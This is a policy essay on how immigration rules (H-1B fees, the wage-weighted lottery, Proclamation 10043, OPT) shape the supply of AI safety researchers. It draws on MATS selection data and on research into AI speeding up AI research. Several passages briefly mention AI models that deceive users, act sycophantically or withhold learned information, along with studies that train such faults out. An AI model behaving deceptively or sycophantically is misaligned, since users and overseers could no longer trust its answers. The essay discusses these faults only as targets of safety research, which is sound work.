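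This gives only limited support to selection by price, because in the formula an employer's willingness to pay depends on how much it saves on wages as well as on how good the worker is. A 15% wage discount saves the employer $112,500 over six years on a $125,000 salary, but $270,000 on a $300,000 one. A fee would therefore favour highly paid occupations even if the people in them were not exceptional. Borjas also models a fee on every new hire at a for-profit firm, whereas the 2025 charge exempted students who changed to an H-1B without leaving the country.

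The evidence that pay reflects ability is better in finance. When a hedge fund's success rate in the H-1B lottery was 43 percentage points higher, its risk-adjusted returns rose by about two percentage points a year, according to *Immigrants in Finance*. The gains came mainly from highly paid H-1B workers with postgraduate degrees. But a hedge fund's product is money, so it can pay a good researcher out of the profits she makes.

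The government can also select by wage without charging a fee. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began to weight the lottery by the four wage levels. A job at the top level gets four entries, and one at the bottom level gets one. In the preamble to the rule, DHS said it wanted to favour more skilled and better-paid workers while leaving employers some chance at every level. When it proposed the change in September 2025, it projected the odds in the middle column below. The last column gives the resulting chance of selection for someone who enters three lotteries at the same level.

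| Wage level | Chance in one lottery | Chance of at least one win in three |
|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 15% | 39% |
| II | 31% | 67% |
| III | 46% | 84% |
| IV (highest) | 61% | 94% |

DHS also hoped the change would protect American workers. Some researchers project that it will not significantly affect those workers' wages, according to The Regulatory Review's *Competing Visions of H-1B Reform* (2026).

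Salary is a poor measure of the value of safety research at a non-profit. An employer's offer depends on what the work will earn and how much money the employer has. If a researcher finds a better way to detect deception in AI models, most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay her or her employer. Her salary comes from a grant whose size depends on the funder's budget, but a company that hires her to make its models more capable can expect to sell the result.

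Suppose, for illustration, that a non-profit offers a foreign researcher $120,000 a year for safety research, and an AI company offers her $600,000 for capabilities research. A $100,000 fee would add 14% to the non-profit's cost of paying her for six years, but less than 3% to the company's. The fee would make the capabilities job relatively easier to fill, even if the safety job mattered more.

The wage ranking does not affect cap-exempt employers, but they faced the $100,000 charge when they hired from abroad because the government announced no exception for them, as Milliken notes. The secretary of homeland security could waive the charge in the national interest, but a small organisation could hardly rely on a waiver when planning its hiring. A non-profit that does not qualify for the cap exemption would face both the charge and the ranking. Safety teams at the largest AI companies would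 probably do well, since they can afford the charge and pay enough to reach the higher wage levels. If so, selection by price would shift foreign safety researchers from independent organisations to the companies whose models those organisations examine. Neither DHS nor Borjas considers this effect.

### Keeping technology from rival states

Trump's 2025 proclamation calls abuse of the H-1B a threat to national security, but it is mostly about fraud and Americans losing interest in scientific careers. The argument about spying is clearer in Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020 and Joe Biden left in force. It accuses the Chinese government of using some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property".

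Proclamation 10043 bars Chinese citizens from entering the US on an F-1 or J-1 visa for graduate study or research if they have ties to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Under that strategy, the Chinese government tries to turn civilian research to military use. The ties can be past or present, and include studying at such an organisation, working there or receiving its money. The ban does not cover undergraduates, permanent residents, people entering on an H-1B visa or people in fields the US government considers irrelevant to the strategy. CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year.

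The risk is especially serious in AI because a trained model consists of numbers, called weights, that a thief can copy. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without paying to train it. A researcher can also leave with knowledge of how a laboratory trains its models, which is harder to guard because she carries it in her head.

Such theft does happen. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The case is stronger evidence for strict controls inside AI companies than for restrictions on students, because Proclamation 10043 would not prevent a company from hiring an engineer like Ding on an H-1B.

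Opponents of broad screening object that it judges people by where they have studied or worked rather than by what they have done. A 22-year-old from the Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close military ties, would probably fail the test even if she spent her whole degree on translation software. Many of the people it excludes would probably have stayed in America, as most of the leading Chinese AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study did. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026) argues that international education is the main way the United States recruits and keeps highly skilled STEM workers. If the government refuses a student, it may lose a future American researcher and leave her to work for China instead.

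Screening can also drive away people who have already settled. From 2018 to 2022 the Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the prosecution of several academics. A later survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. That figure does not show how many left, and academics with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But even a small rise in departures could lose the country more knowledge than the screening protects, because established scientists know more than new students. Still, long residence does not make someone safe, since Ding was living in California when he copied the files.

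The security argument applies more strongly to some safety researchers than to others, though this too is an inference. Interpretability researchers and people who develop alignment training often need to work directly with a model's weights. If a company limited access to its strongest models by nationality, these researchers would be among the first to lose their jobs or be unable to do them properly. An outside evaluator who only sends questions to a model and studies the answers poses much less risk.

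Unlike most trade secrets, safety findings can also be useful when they spread. If a graduate student returns to Beijing knowing how to tell when a model is deceiving its users, Chinese models may become safer, which would benefit people elsewhere too. The security case for restricting entry is therefore strongest for people with access to weights or unpublished training methods. It is much weaker for a doctoral student whose safety research will be public anyway, yet Proclamation 10043 can bar that student and does not cover an engineer on an H-1B visa.

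## The case that admitting more AI researchers raises the risk from AI

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI argue that skilled immigration brings in far more capabilities researchers than safety researchers, so AI becomes powerful sooner and safety researchers have less time to prepare. They conclude that admitting more AI researchers can make the world more dangerous even if a few of them do excellent safety work. This puts them at odds with both supporters of skilled immigration and most of its opponents, who agree that faster AI research would be good for the United States.

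The argument has appeared mostly in online debates among people concerned about AI risk, and its supporters have suggested several policies. The strictest is to end high-skilled immigration programmes. A milder one would keep the H-1B visa but bar its holders from working on AI, or on some kinds of AI, while the government used its science budget to draw researchers into other fields. Under that policy, a country could admit more chemists and economists than it does now.

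Another idea is to persuade countries with modest AI industries to take more science graduates from China, which might slow Chinese AI without speeding up American AI. Someone who looked into this named Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore as candidates, since few other countries had enough AI work to attract such people but not so much as to defeat the purpose. The policy might also attract people who would otherwise have gone to the United States. That would help if the main danger is the overall speed of AI, but not if it is China catching up.

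The argument is awkward for Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which has funded both AI safety research and easier skilled migration.

### Eleven other papers for each safety paper

Paper counts at the main machine-learning conferences give a rough idea of the imbalance. In 2026 there were about eleven other papers for each safety paper, down from about 300 in 2019. Many of the other papers, such as those on better ways to read X-rays, do little to bring dangerous AI closer. But AI companies keep much of their most important capabilities research secret, so the counts leave it out.

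The share of safety researchers among the people admitted depends on the visa, so the next twelve may not necessarily split eleven to one between other work and safety. A higher H-1B cap would mainly help companies that enter the lottery, and most of their jobs have nothing to do with safety. A J-1 fellowship at a university safety group would admit almost only safety researchers.

Even if the twelve did divide that way, they might do more good than harm. Suppose the safety researcher reduces the risk from AI by b, and each of the other eleven raises it by h. The group reduces the risk overall if b is more than 11 times h. That is possible, because so few people work on safety research that one more could make a large difference, while many of the other eleven may do work that somebody else would soon have done anyway.

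The ratio also matters less than it seems. If newcomers divide between the two kinds of research as existing researchers do, both workforces grow by the same percentage, whether the ratio is 11 to 1 or 300 to 1. Whether adding 1% to both makes the world safer then depends on how much difference extra people make to each.

### Would refusing researchers slow AI down?

A common reply is that a researcher whom the United States refuses will do the same work elsewhere. Companies sometimes move skilled jobs abroad when they cannot get visas. If she is just as productive in Toronto or Beijing, refusing her does not slow the advance of AI.

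Supporters of open immigration cannot easily use this reply, because they usually believe that people achieve much more in America. Stricter H-1B and F-1 rules harm innovation worldwide, according to *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S.*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. If that is true of AI, refusing researchers slows the technology down, as supporters of restriction hope.

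Others reply that a lead could let cautious countries slow down later, as the proponents of strategic immigration argued in 2017. This reply assumes that extra researchers affect a country's progress, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusals change nothing. It also depends on how the leading country uses its lead. Suppose that attracting Chinese researchers brings powerful AI six months sooner in the United States and delays it by three months in China, so that the American lead grows by nine months. If the United States spent all nine on safety, powerful AI would arrive three months later than it would have without the immigrants. If it spent fewer than six, powerful AI would arrive sooner.

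One version of this plan combines easier immigration from China with stricter security. American export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreign citizen as exporting it to that person's country, so the government could use it to keep Chinese researchers away from the most advanced AI models. The plan's proponent expects these researchers to take jobs in neighbouring fields, where they would not speed up the development of those models, but also expects this to free Americans to concentrate on developing them. To the extent that Americans do so, admitting the Chinese researchers would speed up that development indirectly.

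A third reply is that AI work is too hard to define in visa law. Economists routinely run regressions, and even a simple one can count as machine learning, so a visa officer might refuse an economist because her CV mentions regression.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem in trying to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use it for safety. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity correctly, and that it is better to count too much as capabilities work than too little. They could also ignore activities that use little computing power. Visa officers would find both choices harder to defend, because each safety researcher misclassified as a capabilities researcher would be shut out, and a researcher who uses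 little computing power may still have an important idea about capabilities.

A rule based on the employer would be easier to apply, because H-1B petitions already name it. Congress could stop companies that train very large models from sponsoring anyone. But those companies also employ safety researchers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 85 of the people in the 2025 headcount, though DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

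This problem leads to a fourth reply, that visa restrictions keep out safety researchers too. One participant in the debate wrote that visa problems had forced many of the people they considered most effective in AI safety to leave Berkeley. That is an anecdote, and it fits poorly with the first reply, because if capabilities researchers carry on elsewhere, safety researchers might do the same. The two replies are compatible only if safety research is harder to continue abroad than capabilities research. It may well be, since safety jobs cluster around San Francisco and London, while companies in many countries hire machine-learning engineers. A broad restriction would then stop a larger share of safety researchers than of capabilities researchers from continuing their work, which is the opposite of what its supporters want.

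### Researchers and computing power

Restricting the immigration of AI researchers can slow AI only if progress depends on them, and progress also depends on computing power. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less computing power than outsiders had typically estimated. Since people have designed most of these algorithms, Kaplan's account seems to support restriction. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

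In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett estimated how much computing power went into developing 36 innovations used in two large language models. Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which suggests that people matter a good deal.

The effect of a researcher's talent is hard to separate from the effect of the computing power she can use, because many ideas become more valuable as models grow. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher who cannot join a leading laboratory may therefore contribute less to AI, even if she is just as inventive elsewhere.

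A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If a tenth of the world's capabilities researchers stopped work and computing power stayed the same, software progress would slow by 5.6% (0.9^0.55 ≈ 0.944). Algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, so overall progress would slow by 3% to 5%. A year's progress would take about two weeks longer. Only a drastic visa policy could have that effect, because many of the people it kept out would continue doing AI research elsewhere.

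The same model helps to show whether having 1% more capabilities researchers and 1% more safety researchers would be good or bad. The extra capabilities researchers would shorten the time before dangerous AI arrives by 0.33% to 0.44%. In the time left, the safety field would get slightly more done if its extra researchers raised its yearly output by 0.55%, but less if they raised it by only 0.2%. Nobody seems to know the true figure, which could be high because the field is small, or low because newcomers cannot find mentors or funding. The calculation also leaves out everything else that takes time, such as passing laws.

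People who want to slow AI have more direct methods than immigration policy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not pass a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan wants to collaborate on such shared measures, while Tadepalli thinks the evidence favours restricting the computing power used for research. Either approach could slow the development of the most powerful systems without sending safety researchers home.

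### When AI does the research

AI now does part of the research, which could make additional researchers less important for both capabilities and safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

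In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive AI must have made researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, so researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

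Other factors could explain at least part of the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and before AI could help much with research. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

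The effect of immigration policy depends heavily on whether AI multiplies people's work or replaces it. Imagine a laboratory where AI lets 100 researchers produce as much as 1,000 would without it. If AI makes each person ten times as productive, losing ten people costs the laboratory 10% of its research labour. If AI does the work of 900 researchers by itself, losing ten people costs 1%. Cotra describes something closer to the first case, in which every researcher has ten days for each day that passes outside. Foreign researchers would then matter as much as they do now, at least while AI still needed people to direct it.

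Direct evidence shows that AI can replace some human work on safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, testing one method after another. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

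The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the humans. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score. The agents could also use benchmarks to check whether each attempt had worked. Safety researchers have no comparable test for some of their hardest problems, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

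AI is also worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

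These results suggest that extra safety researchers will contribute less if they mainly devise fixes for faults that existing tests can measure. People who can design new tests or recognise a promising proposal may become more valuable, because agents will produce many more methods for them to assess. If so, visas for experienced researchers, such as the O-1, would matter more for safety in the short run than student visas.

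Student visas also take years to have an effect. Someone who begins a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032, by which time AI may do most of both safety and capabilities research. That automation would not remove the worry that AI development is moving too fast. Human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow", according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, but AI systems that take over their work will still need enough time to do it.

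### Admitting safety researchers alone

A country would avoid most of this dilemma if it admitted more safety researchers without admitting more capabilities researchers. It could start with existing visas. For example, the British government could appoint an AI safety body to endorse applicants for its Global Talent visa.

No country appears to have a visa or endorsement route reserved for safety researchers. The nearest proposals cover AI in general. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a narrow visa to help secure American dominance in AI, and The Independent has reported a call for a British AI-talent visa that would exempt holders from the immigration health surcharge.

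Chen worked on the study of automated researchers through the Anthropic Fellows Program, a safety fellowship. A fellowship does not by itself give anyone the right to enter a country, so a foreign fellow may still need a visa designed for another purpose.

A safety-only route would also need a definition of safety research. If officials cannot define AI work, they probably cannot define this much smaller part of it, especially as some alignment training also makes models more useful. Expert endorsers would probably identify it better than visa officers, but they could not control what researchers did later. A researcher with a Global Talent visa can leave a safety group for a capabilities team without asking permission. A visa tied to one job would make that harder, but it would also make it harder to leave a bad employer or start a new safety organisation.

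Even an imperfect scheme could be useful because the safety field is small. Thirty extra safety researchers would increase the 2025 headcount by about 5%. If half later moved to capabilities research, the scheme would still have added one safety researcher for each capabilities researcher, a far better ratio than one to eleven.

The United States has shown little sign of using immigration policy to shape AI in this way. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy".

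## The case that jobs, mentors and money limit safety research more than visas do

About 17 people applied for each place in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a fellowship in which experienced AI safety researchers supervise newcomers for about three months. If several of those 17 could have done the work, another can take the place when one is refused a visa. On this view, the number of jobs, supervisors and grants determines the size of the safety workforce, and visa policy mainly affects who is in it.

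Doran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary firms, which seemed to find the same skills elsewhere when they lost the H-1B lottery. The argument applies to safety research only if programmes and employers have other good candidates to choose from.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows in three stages. Applicants first described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. A language model then scored the rest. For the empirical track, which three quarters of applicants chose, the score was:

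0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical ability + 0.15 × soft skills

Applicants who did well could apply to particular mentors, who set work tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
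| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS also trains people in AI policy, but 107 of the 126 offers went to people who had chosen the empirical track, so most of the places were probably in technical safety research.

### How many of the rejected could have done the work?

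At least 63 people who did not get an offer from MATS could probably do safety research. Mentors ranked 189 people, and MATS put the 63 without an offer on a waiting list. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that the size of the cohort limits how many people get offers, but not how many people mentors can rank.

This reserve could make up for a fairly large loss. If a new visa rule barred a third of the 189, the remaining 126 would exactly fill the cohort. In practice, though, a mentor who works on interpretability may not want someone from the waiting list who trained for something else. If the rule barred more than a third, MATS would need people whom no mentor had ranked, though mentors might have ranked more people if they had expected to need them.

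Many applicants whom the mentors passed over may have been just as good as those they ranked, because the selection process does not reliably distinguish between strong applicants. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that mentors ranked only 38% of the top-scoring tenth of empirical applicants who reached them. The analysis concludes that applicants with low scores have almost no chance, but its own figures show that mentors ranked 30% of the third-lowest tenth, a larger share than in some tenths well above the middle.

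The scores also predict later performance poorly. Among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by Anthropic, the correlation between score and result was only 0.05. All 87 had passed earlier rounds of selection, which tends to weaken the measured correlation. But MATS (2026) reports that across three earlier cohorts, information from the application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. If MATS cannot reliably tell its 100th-best applicant from its 200th, replacing one with the other should make little difference to average performance. But this evidence does not show that the 200th is good, since MATS has no mentors' ratings for people it rejected.

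Returning applicants are better evidence. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15% of returning applicants and 6% of first-time applicants. Nearly half of the ranked applicants whose history MATS knew (86 of 188) had applied before, presumably without success in most cases. Mentors wanted these people in 2026, and they had been available to an earlier cohort, though some had no doubt improved since then.

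The reserve may also be smaller than the number of applications suggests. Applications rose from 1,296 to 2,210 between the last two cohorts, but the share of applicants with doctorates apparently fell from 28% to 8%, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The 8% figure may be too low, because a quarter of the 2026 applicants are not listed under any level of education.

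Insiders disagree about whether greater competition has produced better fellows. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. A critic replied that the typical fellow had become worse, and that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected this. MATS's later analysis supports neither side, since mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, though mentors may be comparing fellows only with others in the same cohort.

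Other programmes provide better evidence against a large reserve of strong applicants. An organiser who studied AI safety fellowships in early 2026 found that many left places unfilled even though they rejected nearly everyone who applied. At those programmes, a strong applicant who cannot get a visa may leave a place empty.

### What happens to MATS alumni

MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Astra, a similar fellowship, reports over 80% for its first cohort (Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*). If these figures are right, a place at MATS usually leads to a career in the field, so filling each place matters a good deal.

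Alumni surveys cannot settle whether this case is right, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply, as MATS warns about its own 2025 survey. The survey received 123 responses, roughly 28% of the 446 fellows MATS counted when it advertised its summer 2026 cohort. MATS's analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents at safety organisations: 50% to 80% or more in the text, but 83% to 100% in the table, depending on the cohort.

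An earlier survey in 2024 had a higher response rate, 46%, and 78% of respondents were doing alignment research. The true share would be 36% if everyone who did not reply had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. The 75% that MATS now reports is therefore plausible but uncertain. More than a third of the alumni doing alignment research in 2024 were working independently rather than for an employer (MATS).

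None of this shows what the rejected applicants did, which matters just as much because a replacement makes up for a lost researcher only if the replacement would otherwise have stayed out of the field. MATS could test this by following the 63 people on its waiting list for a few years. If most of them entered safety research anyway, giving one of them the place of someone refused a visa would add little.

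### What employers say they lack

Fellowships now train far more people than safety organisations seem able to hire. The organiser who studied the programmes estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. That is over three times the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount, and about twice the 1,100 total that includes people in AI policy, governance and advocacy. The imbalance is large even though some people complete more than one fellowship and others already have jobs.

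Few vacancies suit these newcomers. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) covers 69 openings at eight safety organisations in June 2026. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and includes jobs for directors and chiefs of staff as well as researchers.

Employers say a shortage of supervisors limits hiring. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical safety. They said a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore choose people who need little guidance, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise most wanted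 people who could lead work independently. Research managers, who coach researchers and keep projects moving, seem especially hard to find, although they don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves.

AI may make the shortage worse. Several people MATS interviewed had found that experienced engineers notice when an AI agent writes poor code, while junior engineers often accept it. Employers expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years.

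Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its safety fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to do safety work there full-time. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026. But the frontier laboratories tend to assign engineers they already employ to build safety measures into products, and some large organisations told MATS that headcount limits stopped them from hiring people they could have supervised.

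Government institutes add many jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute placed 215 advertisements on a leading job board for the field in the three years to March 2026, and more than half were for jobs requiring research skills. Some public-sector jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, so a work visa is not enough to qualify for them.

Nationality can also be an advantage. In a survey of 38 leaders of organisations concerned with advanced AI, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI were among the hardest people to find (80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025)). Leaders also struggled to find chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, so the results probably apply more to policy and management than to technical research. But where an employer needs someone with a particular language or passport, the next American candidate may not be able to fill the role.

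### More money than people to spend it

Money limits the field less than it did. Estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million given by the main AI safety funders in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These totals are rough, count some grants twice and include policy work. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says it sees "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". By comparison, Kidd estimated that the number of working researchers was growing by about 25% a year.

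The money still reaches organisations slowly, because few people are qualified to decide where it should go. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that leaving the post empty usually delays that money by a year. One reader doubted this and named five organisations, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that could use an extra $10 million. The reply was that good organisations can have funding gaps because they are waiting for a review or want to depend less on one funder. So a lack of money may still hold back a particular group, but it no longer explains why the whole field hires so few juniors.

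Extra money also does little to relieve the shortage of supervisors in the short run. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. If Resolution recruits experienced researchers from existing safety groups, those groups lose supervisors and the field gains none. The field would gain some if Resolution recruited from universities or capabilities research, including people who need visas.

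That makes the argument about replacement weaker for senior researchers. A programme with 17 applicants per place can replace a junior applicant who is refused a visa. But if an employer spends a year finding a team leader who is then refused a visa, it may have nobody else to appoint, and then it cannot hire the juniors who would have joined that team.

### Immigrants who create places

The strongest reply to the case about jobs and money is that mentors and founders are often immigrants themselves, so refusing one of them a visa can remove places for other people of any nationality. Bernstein and colleagues' study of inventors gives this reply some indirect support, since inventors' output fell more after an immigrant co-author died than after an American-born one did.

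MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Losing a mentor with no substitute would therefore remove about 1.2 places per cohort, or up to 3.6 a year now that MATS runs three cohorts. But MATS accepted only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors for winter 2026, so it may have substitutes for mentors too. This seems to conflict with employers' complaints about a lack of supervisors. Perhaps many of the rejected applicants were too inexperienced, or perhaps guiding a fellow for three months is much easier than managing a permanent team.

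Founders are probably harder to replace, and at least one immigrant leader has clearly helped to create many places. Kidd, an Australian physicist, moved from Brisbane to Berkeley and became co-executive director of MATS (BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*). MATS alumni have founded safety organisations such as Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The 2025 headcount included 19 people at Apollo.

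Kidd did not create those jobs alone, and MATS might have grown under an American director. Some of Apollo's staff would have found safety work elsewhere. Nobody seems to have counted the immigrants among safety mentors and founders, so the number of places that depend on them is unknown. Kidd's article names dozens of organisations and several founders but does not discuss where the founders came from.

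A founder who cannot get an American visa may also start the same organisation elsewhere, most plausibly in London, where Apollo is based. The United States would then lose the jobs, but the worldwide total would not fall.

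## Do student visas and post-study work permits change where AI researchers train?

Visa rules can stop an AI researcher from training in a country, either because a consulate refuses her a visa or because she cannot count on staying long enough to finish. They can also affect whether she wants to train there, since many students choose a foreign university partly for the chance to work in the country afterwards. A good post-study work permit may therefore attract a student who will not use it for another six years.

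The same permit also affects how many graduates stay. If the United States abolished OPT, some students would train elsewhere from the start, while others would still come and then leave with their degrees. A student who has to leave after a doctorate in interpretability at Berkeley still has the training, but one who never came may have ended up with a supervisor who has no interest in safety. Nearly all the evidence concerns science and engineering students in general, and some of it doesn't separate the effect on enrolment from the effect on staying.

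### What happened when OPT became longer

The most useful natural experiment began in April 2008, when the United States let STEM graduates stay on OPT for 29 months instead of 12. Other foreign graduates still got 12. Economists can compare how STEM students' behaviour changed with how it changed in a group that gained nothing:

effect = (change among students who could use the extension) − (change in the comparison group)

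The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

*Transition of International Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Students* (Demirci, 2019) uses government records to compare foreign STEM graduates with foreign graduates in other subjects. After the OPT extension, STEM graduates became more likely to stay in the country at first, more likely to use OPT, and spent longer on it. A larger share of them also held a work visa three to six years after graduating, so the effect lasted beyond OPT.

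Between 2008 and 2016, the number of foreign STEM graduates on Optional Practical Training (OPT) grew by over 400%, compared with 88% for other graduates, according to figures quoted in *OPT policy changes and foreign born STEM talent in the U.S.* (Amuedo-Dorantes, Furtado and Xu, 2019). Demand for programmers also grew in those years, so the OPT extension for STEM graduates probably does not explain the whole gap.

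Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues compared the degree fields of two groups of immigrants with American degrees: those who first came to the United States on student visas and those who first came on work visas or green cards. The extension made the student-visa group 18% more likely to have a STEM degree, a rise of about nine percentage points. Among people whose highest degree was a master's, the increase was 33%. But the survey covered only people still living in the United States, so the STEM share could have risen because the extension persuaded more STEM graduates to stay, even if no student chose a different field.

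Some students seem to have changed course, but mostly those not already committed to science. For example, foreign students with non-STEM bachelor's degrees became more likely to take a STEM master's, but the extension had no apparent effect on whether STEM graduates did so. Most future AI researchers already have a degree in computing or mathematics when they apply to graduate school, so they resemble the students whose choices did not change.

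Khoo's *If You Extend It, They Will Come* (2023) avoided the problem of missing leavers by using enrolment records for about 806,000 students who started degrees at Ohio's 13 public universities between 2004 and 2015. It compared foreign students with American students. The extension made foreign students 1.8 percentage points more likely to enrol in a STEM subject for bachelor's degrees and 0.6 points more likely for master's degrees. The effect on doctoral enrolment was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the study could have missed a modest effect because only about 12,000 of the students (1.5%), including Americans, were starting doctorates.

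Khoo also found that the share of foreign doctoral students completing a STEM doctorate within five years rose by 3.4 percentage points, or 11%. When the government added subjects such as quantitative economics to the STEM list in 2012, some students who might have chosen a field already on the list chose one of the new ones instead, presumably because they wanted the work permit more than the subject. The study cannot show how many students would otherwise have gone to another country, because it covers only people who enrolled in Ohio.

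Two other studies found larger effects. Amuedo-Dorantes, Shih and Xu compared foreign STEM students with foreign students in other subjects. Khoo points out that this overstates the effect if students switch into STEM from other subjects, because each switch adds to the STEM total and subtracts from the comparison group. Amuedo-Dorantes and Shih used the fact that STEM fields gained longer OPT at different times between 2008 and 2016. They found that the reforms raised the number of STEM degrees completed by 14% to 15%, with clear gains for bachelor's and master's degrees. Americans also completed more STEM degrees, so foreign students do not seem to have displaced them.

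Together, these studies provide fairly strong evidence that longer OPT kept more STEM graduates in the country and drew some students into STEM, but the evidence that it drew in doctoral students is weak.

### Post-study work in Britain, Canada and Australia

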